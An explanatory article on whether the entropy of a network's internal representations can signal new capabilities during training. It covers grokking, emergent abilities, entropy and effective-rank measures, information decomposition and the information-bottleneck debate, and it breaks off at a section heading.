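# Can the entropy of a neural network's representations signal new capabilities during training?

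## Sudden gains during training: grokking and emergent abilities

A neural network learns a task from examples through many small adjustments to its internal numbers. Performance usually improves quickly at first and then more slowly. Some networks, however, perform at the level of guessing for most of their training and then gain an ability over a comparatively short stretch. The loss, which is the error score that training reduces, can stay almost flat before the gain, so someone tracking only the loss may not see it coming.

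Several research groups report that the entropy of a network's internal activity changes in that period, before the ability appears. This entropy measures how evenly the activity spreads over the directions available to it. If the finding is general, developers could use entropy as a warning that a new capability is coming. The warning would be much less useful if the finding holds only on toy tasks, or if entropy also changes in runs where no capability ever appears. Judging the claim requires some background on how networks train and on two lines of research from 2022, one on very small networks and one on large language models.

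### What happens in a training run

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer below, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes a new list upward. The list a layer produces for an input is the *representation* of that input at that layer, and the numbers in it are activations. The top layer outputs a probability for every possible answer.

The weights start out random. At each *training step* the training program feeds the network a batch of examples, computes the *loss*, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of examples on which the network's top answer is right, no matter how small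 its lead over the other answers.

Researchers keep some examples out of training and compute *test accuracy* on them (some papers call it validation accuracy). A network that has memorised its training examples can score 100% on them and no better than chance on the held-out ones. *Weight decay*, a common remedy, shrinks all the weights a little at every training step, which favours solutions with small weights.

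A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network at one training step, which researchers save so they can measure it later. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights. Runs that differ only in seed share one *configuration*, and comparing them shows how much of a result is due to chance.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the word *grokking* to the field in *Grokking*, a short paper from OpenAI. They trained small transformers (the network design behind today's language models) to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was addition modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97 the way hours wrap round at 12, so 45 + 60 gives 8 instead of 105. The table contains 97 × 97 = 9,409 equations. They trained the network on a random fraction of these and kept the rest for validation. Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol,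 with nothing to show that 45 comes after 44, so the network could get the validation equations right only by learning the table's structure from the training equations.

Their best-known pair of curves comes from a related task, division modulo 97, with half of the equations in the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy hardly moved until about step 100,000, and it came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. At step 50,000 the network would have looked badly overfitted, and stopping the run would have seemed reasonable.

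That run is a deliberately extreme case. Power and colleagues left out weight decay and allowed ten times their usual number of steps to show how late generalisation can begin. The time a network takes to generalise also depends heavily on the amount of data. On a task about combining permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table used for training, removing 1% of the training data increased the median time by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rise more or less together, so there is little grokking. On some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the equations. These failures matter for any warning signal, because a run that will never generalise can have the same accuracy curves as one that soon will, until the second run starts to generalise.

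Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. By adjusting for this mismatch, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules and removed it from algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression. Linear regression has no learned representations, so changes in representations cannot explain every case of delayed generalisation, though they may contribute to it in transformers.

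### Steady progress under a flat curve

During the plateau before a sudden gain, training may be searching at random until it happens to find a solution, in which case nothing inside the network could predict the gain. Or it may be making steady progress towards the solution that accuracy doesn't measure.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) compares the two pictures on a task that seems suited to random search. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a few secret positions hold an odd or an even number of ones. With 50 bits and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible triples. A learner that has found two of the three positions still predicts no better than chance, because every wrong subset has zero correlation with the label. Networks of many designs still learned the task, and in nearly all of them the error stayed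 flat for a long time and then dropped rapidly.

The timing did not look like that of a random search, which sometimes succeeds right at the start. In a million trials, no run did. How long a run took depended mostly on its initial weights and much less on which examples it drew. Barak and colleagues explain this through the gradient, the direction in which each step moves the weights. From the beginning, the gradient differs slightly between the secret positions and the others. This difference is at first too small to affect the answers, but training amplifies it step by step. They proved that a simplified network has an error of at least 49% for almost all the time before it succeeds, compared with 50% for guessing.

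They proposed the term *progress measure* for a single number, computed from the state of the training run, that predicts how much longer the run will take. Their example is the largest distance that any one weight has moved from its starting value. This distance grows during the plateau, and it behaves differently when the network trains on pure noise. Later proposed measures also need to be compared with training on noise, since many quantities drift during training whether or not the network is learning anything.

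Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further and worked out exactly what a grokking transformer was building. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, with 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and test accuracy rose towards 100% after around 10,000 epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the training data, and here it equals one step, because every step used all the data.) From the weights and activations they then reconstructed the algorithm:

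1. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. In effect it places the numbers on a circle.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs, through the school identities for the sum of two angles, into the sine and cosine of w(a + b). This amounts to a rotation around the circle.
3. For every candidate answer c it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
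4. It adds up these scores over several values of k.

The last step sums over several frequencies because a single one barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. For any single k, some wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. Different values of k have different near-misses, so the sum has one clear peak. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

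Once they knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in its output, so it falls as the general solution forms. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when those five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network relies more on them and less on memorization. They used these two measures and the ordinary losses to divide training into three phases.

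| Phase | Epochs | Training and test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | training loss falls, test loss stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | both flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | test loss drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network builds the general solution during the long middle phase, with no visible improvement in test performance. Test performance jumps in the third phase, when weight decay removes the memorised answers that were still interfering. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, these networks did not grok.

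The result is encouraging for a warning system because there is something to detect thousands of steps ahead. It is also frustrating, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. Researchers can therefore compute restricted and excluded loss only in hindsight, for one task, and after a great deal of manual work. Nanda and colleagues call for measures that do not depend on the task, and they acknowledge that their own do not show in advance when the jump will come. This is a serious gap by the standard of Barak and colleagues, who wanted a number that predicts the remaining time.

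Others have since proposed more general measures. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish measures based on frequencies, measures of how finely a network divides its input space, and measures from information theory, which include the entropies. In their analysis of a one-layer transformer, weight decay alone pushes the internal codes for the numbers towards an even arrangement, and the existing measures all work because they detect some aspect of that evenness. But an even arrangement is not enough for grokking, because the choice of training examples can limit test accuracy to below 100%. If they are right, a measure could change in the usual way during a run that never fully generalises. Their paper is a preprint about arithmetic on small networks, but the concern applies well beyond that setting.

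### Abilities that appear as models grow

While this work on tiny transformers was going on, Wei, Tay and colleagues at Google, Stanford and elsewhere were studying jumps that came with model size. Their 2022 paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" and collected dozens of cases. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (weights) scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 stayed at chance even at its full 175 billion parameters, and the first model to do better was Google's PaLM at 540 billion.

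Wei and colleagues themselves pointed out that emergence does not depend on model size alone. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Emergent abilities were unsettling because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

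In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a deflationary explanation. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many tests give credit only when every token of the answer is right. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p, and that an answer has ten tokens. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p multiplied by itself ten times. Now let p improve in even steps as models grow:

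| Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The first and third columns change gradually, but the middle column, which a benchmark would report, goes from rare success to success more than half the time. The contrast is greater for smaller models. At p = 0.5, a model gives a perfect answer about once in a thousand tries, so it would most likely score zero on a 200-question test. The formula is rough because errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but it reproduces the shape of the published curves.

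When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's sums by the number of wrong digits, the scores improved smoothly instead of jumping. With more test questions, they found that even the small models got some answers entirely right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error fell below a cutoff. They concluded that some reported abilities look like products of the scoring, but they did not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

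Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, and they found that on six of the emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models that still scored at chance. They thought the explanation incomplete because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct. This objection is weaker than it seems, because multiple-choice answers are also scored as either one or zero, and those jumps disappeared too when Schaeffer and colleagues used a graded score for the LaMDA models.

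Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a better reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models from scratch on the same mixture of text and plotted performance against training loss instead of size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved from the start. On the other four, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The probability the models gave to the correct option, a graded score, showed the same threshold, so the flat stretch on MMLU is not an artefact of all-or-nothing marking. Past the threshold, however, performance improved gradually rather than suddenly.

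*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) similarly finds that results from runs with different seeds still fall into separate clusters under a continuous score. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) argues instead that no score can settle whether a capability is new, because some scores are sensitive to the change and others are not. It argues that the only way to find out is to examine what has changed in the learned representations.

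Apart from the doubts about scoring, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that some supposedly emergent abilities break down into memory, knowledge of language and the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. The general view now falls between accepting and rejecting emergence. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not others, and it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

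### Growth in size and growth in training

Most of the argument about emergence concerns model size. It rests on comparisons between networks of different sizes, usually at the end of training, and the jump appears between one network and the next. Grokking happens within a single network during training. The claims about entropy must also concern a single network during training, because an internal change can come before a capability only if both happen in the same network.

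Grokking and emergent abilities are related. Larger models and longer training both lower the loss, so if Du and colleagues are right that certain abilities appear at a certain loss, a model can gain them by being larger or by training longer. Their evidence includes checkpoints from individual runs, taken about every 43 billion tokens, and they draw the comparison with grokking themselves. Still, a list of abilities that GPT-3 has at 13 billion parameters and lacks at smaller sizes is not evidence of how its activations changed during training.

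The objection about metrics also applies during training, where an all-or-nothing score can make gradual improvement look like a jump. The simplest version of this objection doesn't explain grokking, because the test loss, a continuous score, also turns sharply in the experiments of both Power and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt shifts at the same point in training across several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary composition. Yet restricted loss begins to fall long before the test loss does, so the underlying mechanism grows gradually even though the network's overall behaviour changes sharply.

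*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking any claim of emergence by switching to a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones (an average over both can produce a threshold that neither group has), varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for an internal measure that moves before the visible jump. The last check is hard outside toy problems, because researchers must identify the algorithm a network has learned before they can compute a restricted loss for it. Entropy is much easier to compute because it requires only a checkpoint and a batch of inputs.

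## How the entropy of a representation is measured

Shannon's entropy measures how evenly a whole divides into parts. For proportions p₁, …, p_d that add up to 1, it is H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, where a proportion of zero contributes nothing. H is 0 when one proportion is 1 and reaches its maximum, ln d, when all d proportions are equal.

The entropy formula works on any set of proportions, which causes a lot of confusion. Researchers have applied it to activations, weights, attention patterns and output probabilities, sometimes under the same name. Most claims about new capabilities concern the *spectral entropy* of representations, which describes how a network's activations vary from one input to the next.

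### From activations to one number

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, set out the calculation in full for small transformers that learn modular arithmetic:

1. Choose N inputs, the *probe set*, and keep them fixed throughout training, so that any change in the result comes from the network. Truong and colleagues used 512 equations from the training set.
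2. Choose a layer. Theirs was the penultimate one, the last representation before the output, which has d = 128 activations per input.
3. Run a checkpoint on the probe set and write the activations in a table Z with N rows and d columns.
4. Centre the table by subtracting each column's mean from that column.
5. Form the *covariance matrix*, ZᵀZ/N. This is a d × d table with the variance of each activation on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere.
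6. Find its *eigenvalues* λ₁, …, λ_d. If each input is a point in d-dimensional space, the probe set forms a cloud of points, and the eigenvalues are the variances along the cloud's own perpendicular axes, starting with the longest.
7. Divide each eigenvalue by their sum, which gives the share of the total variance along each axis: p_k = λ_k / Σλ.
8. Put the shares into the entropy formula.

H is then converted into one of two measures. Dividing H by ln d gives the *normalised spectral entropy*, which runs from 0 to 1. Raising e to the power H gives the *effective rank*, which runs from 1 to d. If the variance is spread equally over k directions and is zero in the rest, the effective rank is exactly k, so it can be treated as a rough count of the directions the representation uses.

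In a layer with four activations whose shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the largest share contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250 to the entropy and each of the other three contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, for a total of 0.940.

| Shares of variance | H | Normalised entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.940 | 0.68 | 2.56 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

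The same conversion makes published values easier to interpret. Truong and colleagues found an average normalised entropy of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%. At d = 128, this corresponds to an effective rank of 128^0.609, or about 19. Their networks began training at about 0.78, an effective rank of 44. In a layer of width 1,024, however, 0.609 would correspond to an effective rank of 68, so neither normalised entropy nor effective rank can be compared directly across widths.

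An effective rank of 19 also doesn't mean that the network uses only 19 directions. If half the variance lies along one direction and the other half is spread equally over 100 more, the effective rank is 20, the same as for 20 equal directions. The effective rank doesn't depend on which directions carry the variance, either. Two networks can have the same entropy even if one has its variance along the sines and cosines that solve modular addition and the other has it along directions that are useless for the task.

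### Two formulas called RankMe

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) brought effective rank into wide use for judging representations. Its purpose was to choose between image networks trained without labels, where the loss indicates little about quality. It uses a smooth measure, credited to a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli, rather than a count of the non-zero directions, because rounding errors alone make almost every direction slightly non-zero.

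Their version starts from the *singular values* of the table Z, which are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues when Z is centred. Taking square roots before computing the shares makes a large difference. In the example above, the square roots of 0.7 and 0.1 are 0.837 and 0.316, and the four square roots sum to 1.785. The shares become 0.469, 0.177, 0.177 and 0.177, and the effective rank is 3.58, compared with 2.56 from the eigenvalues of the same activations.

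Taking square roots shrinks the relative differences between directions, so the singular-value version is never lower than the eigenvalue version. It can be much higher when many directions each carry a little variance. For the network with half its variance along one direction and half spread over 100, the effective rank is 20 by eigenvalues and about 89 by singular values.

One version can rise while the other falls. When variance is split equally between two directions, both versions give 2. If training then shifts 90% of the variance to one direction and leaves 1% on each of ten others, the eigenvalue version falls to 1.7 while the singular-value version rises to 6.5. Researchers could therefore report the same change as a mild collapse or a large expansion, depending on which version they used.

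Researchers use the name RankMe for both versions. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compute it from covariance eigenvalues and also describe it as a von Neumann entropy, a term from quantum physics for the same formula. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) computes it from singular values. A RankMe of 20 in one paper therefore isn't comparable to a RankMe of 20 in the other.

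Li and colleagues add a second measure, the exponent α in a power law fitted to the eigenvalues, λ_i ∝ i^(−α). A larger α means the eigenvalues fall off faster, which corresponds to lower entropy. Unlike effective rank, α does not scale with the width of the layer.

No value of effective rank is good in general. Garrido and colleagues found that among networks trained with the same method, those with a higher effective rank mostly performed better, though a high rank did not guarantee good performance. They advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method, since other things also affect performance. In the grokking experiments of Truong and colleagues, by contrast, generalisation follows a fall in entropy.

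### Choices that move the number

Even with one formula, the result depends on decisions that a paper may mention only in an appendix.

Centring the activations, which means subtracting their average, can matter as much as the choice between eigenvalues and singular values. Suppose the activations have variance 1 in each of four directions and an average of 4 along the first. With centring, the effective rank is 4. Without it, the average adds 4² = 16 to the first variance, so the four values become 17, 1, 1 and 1, and the effective rank drops to 1.8. Without centring, a shift in the average activation during training can therefore look like a collapse even when the activations are as spread out as before. Truong and colleagues subtract the mean, and Li and colleagues assume centred features. The RankMe formula of Garrido and colleagues has no centring step.

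The result also depends on which layer is measured. Billa measured every layer of transformers that learned eight tasks at once. In all 32 task-model combinations he examined, the layers nearest the output collapsed most and the earliest layers least. Li and colleagues saw the same sequence of rises and falls in the intermediate layers of their language models as in the last layer. The choice of layer may therefore affect the size of the changes but not their broad pattern.

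The choice of probe inputs matters because the covariance matrix describes the network's response only to those inputs. Truong and colleagues tested how much it matters by computing the entropy on both training and test equations in ten runs. At the moment of grokking, the averages were 0.606 and 0.614, and the two values were almost perfectly correlated across runs (r = 0.998). This is only limited reassurance, because both probe sets come from the same small table of sums. Billa uses a separate probe set for each task, so one checkpoint has several effective ranks. Li and colleagues feed in general web text and keep only the representation of each passage's last token, from which the model predicts the next token. They report that their overall pattern holds across sample sizes, passage lengths and datasets.

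The number of inputs limits the effective rank, because N points span at most N directions, or N − 1 after centring, however wide the layer is. Billa used 200 inputs per task for layers of width 128 to 1,024, so the effective rank could not exceed 200 even in the widest model. His lowest values, about 2 for modular arithmetic, are far below that limit, so the limit is more likely to distort measurements of how far the rank recovers after a collapse than of how far it falls.

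Even below the ceiling, small samples lower the measured effective rank, because chance makes the variance look larger in some directions than in others. If activations are random with equal variance in all 128 directions, the true effective rank is 128. For a sample of 512 inputs, the size Truong and colleagues used, a standard approximation from random-matrix theory gives about 113. For 200 inputs at width 1,024, it gives about 181. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images after checking that this was enough for an accurate estimate. The problem affects comparisons within one run less than comparisons between models of different widths, because N and d stay fixed during a run.

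The scale of individual activations is harder to settle by convention. Multiplying all activations by the same factor or rotating the whole cloud of activations doesn't change the entropy, because the shares of variance stay the same, but stretching a single activation does. If four activations vary independently and equally, doubling one of them multiplies its variance by four and lowers the effective rank from 4 to 3.2. In the penultimate layer, training could double that activation and halve the weights applied to it without changing any output. The entropy therefore depends on how the network represents its function internally, not just on which function it computes, and measuring before or after a normalisation step can give different answers.

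Truong and colleagues measured the entropy every 200 steps, so they can't date a change more precisely than that. Comparisons between runs also depend on when a researcher measures the entropy.

### Other quantities with similar names

At least five other quantities go by similar names. They differ in which proportions go into the formula.

| Quantity | Proportions in the formula | Meaning of a low value |
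|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy of representations | shares of activation variance in each direction | the inputs differ along few directions |
| Spectral entropy of a weight matrix | singular values of one layer's weights, scaled to sum to one | the layer acts mainly along few directions |
| Attention entropy | weights that an attention head gives to the tokens it reads | the head draws on few tokens |
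| Entropy of the output distribution | probabilities of the possible answers to one input | the network is confident |
| Entropy of discretised activations | share of inputs in each interval of an activation's range | the values cluster together |
| Effective rank of gradients | eigenvalues of a matrix that compares the gradients of single examples | the examples push the weights in similar directions |

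Truong and colleagues distinguish their measure from the entropy of weight matrices and the entropy of attention. DeMoss and colleagues (2024) used the entropy of weight matrices, which can be computed without any inputs, to study grokking and added it to the training objective as a penalty. Zhai and colleagues (2023) studied the entropy of attention, which describes how a transformer combines information from different tokens, and treated a collapse in this entropy as a sign of unstable training. A fall in one of these measures is not evidence that the others have fallen.

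Output entropy is perhaps the easiest to confuse with spectral entropy, because the last representation determines the output probabilities. But output entropy is calculated for a single input, while spectral entropy depends on how representations differ across many inputs. A network that has learned addition modulo 97 can assign almost all the probability to one answer for each input, which makes its output entropy near zero. Its representations must still differ from one answer to another, and their spectral entropy depends on how those differences are spread over directions, regardless of the output entropy.

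*Discretising* activations means dividing the range of each one into intervals, or bins, and counting how many inputs fall into each bin. Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, compute the entropy of these counts for each activation and average the results. Because the bins run from the smallest value to the largest, stretching an activation doesn't change this measure, though it would change the spectral entropy. Duplication between activations doesn't lower their average either. If two activations always have the same value, and that value spreads evenly over its range, the binned entropy of each is at its maximum, but the points lie on a straight line, so the spectral entropy is zero. Conklin and Smith acknowledge that their measure has limited power to track dependencies between activations, and that binning reflects clustering more than the true entropy of the space.

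### Mutual information

The entropies so far describe one set of proportions at a time. *Mutual information* connects two variables. It is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy of Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information is zero only when X and Y are independent, so it detects relationships that correlation misses. With base-2 logarithms, both entropy and mutual information are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

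Conklin and Smith measured the normalised binned entropy of representations in a transformer that turned questions about films into database queries. At the end of training, it was 0.953 across all representations and averaged 0.900 across representations of the same word in different questions. The difference, 0.053, is their estimate of how much knowing the word reduces uncertainty about a typical activation. Most of the variation therefore came from something other than the word's identity, such as its context.

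Estimates made by sorting activations into bins depend on the bins chosen, and researchers disagree about what mutual information means in a network whose inputs fully determine its activations.

### Redundancy and synergy

When several neurons carry information about an answer, mutual information gives the total but not how the neurons share it. They may all carry the same information, or the answer may be readable only from their combination. *Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the total into parts. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the parts are redundancy R (available from either source), unique information U₁ and U₂ (available from one source only) and synergy S (available only from both together):

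- I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁
- I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂
- I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The standard example of synergy is XOR, where the target is 1 if exactly one of two random bits is 1. Knowing either bit alone leaves the target equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the mutual informations on the left of the first two equations are both zero. If no part can be negative, R, U₁ and U₂ are then all zero. The two bits together determine the target completely, so they provide one bit of information about it, all of which is synergy. XOR is the smallest case of the hidden-parity task that Barak and colleagues studied.

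The result is the opposite when both sources are copies of a one-bit target. Each source alone provides one bit about the target, and the two together still provide only one. The only solution without negative parts is one bit of redundancy, with every other part equal to zero.

These two examples have clear answers only because they are extreme. In general, there are three equations and four unknowns, so solving them requires a definition of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common choice, *minimum mutual information*, which sets R to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). It is the usual definition for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables. It may be inappropriate for other variables, but it is still an upper bound on redundancy.

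The weakness appears when the sources are two independent bits and the target is the pair of them. Each source provides one bit about the target, and together they provide two. Minimum mutual information gives one bit of redundancy, even though the sources share nothing, because it compares only how much information each source provides, not what that information is. The equations then also require one bit of synergy.

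| System | I(X₁;Y) | I(X₂;Y) | I(X₁,X₂;Y) | Redundancy | Unique (each) | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair of bits, minimum mutual information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pair of bits, no redundancy between independent sources | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Some theorists reject the last row, even though it looks obviously right. The target has four equally likely outcomes, which could just as well be called A, B, C and D. They argue that if information should not depend on names, then nothing marks this target as a pair of separate bits, which weakens the intuition behind the last row.

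Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and report no consensus on the best one. More work on definitions may not produce a consensus, because some reasonable requirements contradict each other. With three or more sources, no definition can meet all five of these requirements: treat the sources symmetrically, give a single source its full mutual information, stay the same when outcomes are renamed, keep every part non-negative, and assign no redundancy to the independent bits in the last example. Anyone who claims that synergy rises during training therefore needs to state which definition of redundancy they used.

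The difference between synergy and redundancy, S − R, does not depend on how redundancy is defined. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives S − R = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y), where the right side contains only ordinary mutual information. A definition that increases redundancy must therefore increase synergy by the same amount, as the two rows for the pair of bits show.

The *O-information*, which Rosas and colleagues introduced in 2019, extends this balance to any number n of variables, without singling one out as the target:

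Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁, …, Xₙ) + Σ [H(X_j) − H(all the variables except X_j)]

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. For XOR, with the target counted as the third variable, the joint entropy is 2 bits, each variable has 1 bit and each pair has 2, so Ω = 2 + 3 − 6 = −1. For the copied bit, every entropy is 1 bit, so Ω = 1 + 3 − 3 = +1. For the pair of bits, Ω is 0, which could mean that redundancy and synergy are equal or that both are absent.

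O-information also takes much less computation than a full decomposition, which has four parts for two sources, 18 for three and 7,579 for five. Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit for a full decomposition below six variables, so a layer with 128 neurons has far too many. Researchers therefore analyse small groups of neurons and combine the results, or use only a summary such as Ω. They must also choose the target and decide whether the sources are neurons, attention heads or whole layers, because the theory specifies neither.

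## Why compression might accompany generalisation

A learner with less room to memorise its examples has to rely on what they have in common. This old idea from statistics is the usual reason to expect a link between entropy and how well a network handles new inputs, since the definition of entropy doesn't imply one. Two theories make the idea precise. In *information bottleneck* theory, a good network discards the details of its input that don't matter for the answer. In *description-length* theory, a good network is one whose weights fit into a short file. There are also narrower models, such as the one Li and colleagues built for the phases of language-model training.

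### The information bottleneck

Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to summarise one variable in order to predict another. If X is the input, Y the answer and T the summary, the best summary minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

Here I(X;T) is how much information the summary retains about the input, I(T;Y) is how much it retains about the answer, and a larger β puts more weight on retaining information about the answer.

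Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treated each layer of a network as such a summary and tracked both quantities through training. The inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 bits, all equally likely, and the network had to answer yes or no for each. The strings fell into 64 groups, and apart from a little noise the correct answer depended only on the group. A layer could in principle reduce its information about the input from 12 bits to 6 or fewer without losing anything relevant. The networks had at most 12 neurons in a layer and used the tanh activation function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and counted how many strings fell in each combination of bins.

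Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw the same two phases across 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples. For the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the answer. Over the next thousands of epochs, the layers lost information about the input. After about 350 epochs, the gradients were small compared with their random fluctuations from batch to batch, so the weights moved almost at random among settings with low training error. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this random movement erased details of the input, and they believed that the resulting compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit.

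Their own results complicate this claim. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers still compressed but lost information about the answer as they did so, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby blamed much of the overfitting on the compression. The timing is also awkward for anyone who wants an early warning. They computed I(T;Y) over all the patterns, so it reflects performance on unseen inputs. In networks with six hidden layers it reached its full value at the output within 400 epochs, which is roughly when compression began. The paper was also slow to go through peer review: Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, his dissertation, still counted it among his manuscripts not yet published in a peer-reviewed venue. (The first author's name appears in both spellings.)

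In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common activation function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers.

They explained the difference with a single neuron. Suppose the input follows a bell curve and the neuron multiplies it by a weight w before applying tanh. When w is small, the outputs stay near zero and occupy few bins. As w grows, they spread over more bins and the binned entropy rises. As w grows further, tanh *saturates*, meaning that nearly every output is close to −1 or 1. Most outputs are then in the two end bins, and the entropy falls towards 1 bit. With ReLU, half the inputs give zero, but the outputs for the rest spread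 more widely as w grows, so the entropy keeps rising. A tanh network whose weights grow during training can therefore appear to compress simply because its neurons saturate. The weights grew significantly in the networks of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby.

Randomness turned out to be unnecessary too. When Saxe and colleagues computed every training step from the full training set, which removes the batch-to-batch fluctuations, the tanh networks compressed just the same. They also found all four combinations of compression and generalisation:

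| | Generalises well | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses | tanh network in the original set-up | tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns |
| Does not compress | ReLU network; some linear networks | linear network in a setting prone to overfitting |

In another of their experiments, a linear network received 30 inputs that determined the answer and 70 that were irrelevant to it. The hidden layer's information about the irrelevant inputs grew at first and then fell, while its total information about the input showed no compression. The network did discard what it didn't need, as the theory predicts, but it did so while fitting the relevant inputs rather than in a separate phase afterwards. A measure that covers a whole layer can miss this kind of compression.

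Tishby's side replied on OpenReview, where the paper was reviewed. They wrote that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and they presented a ReLU network that did go through both phases (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022, *Information Bottleneck*). Saxe and colleagues repeated their measurements with two other estimators and still did not find the two phases. In 2019 Noshad and colleagues used another estimator on Saxe and colleagues' ReLU counterexample and found both phases.

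### What the estimates measured

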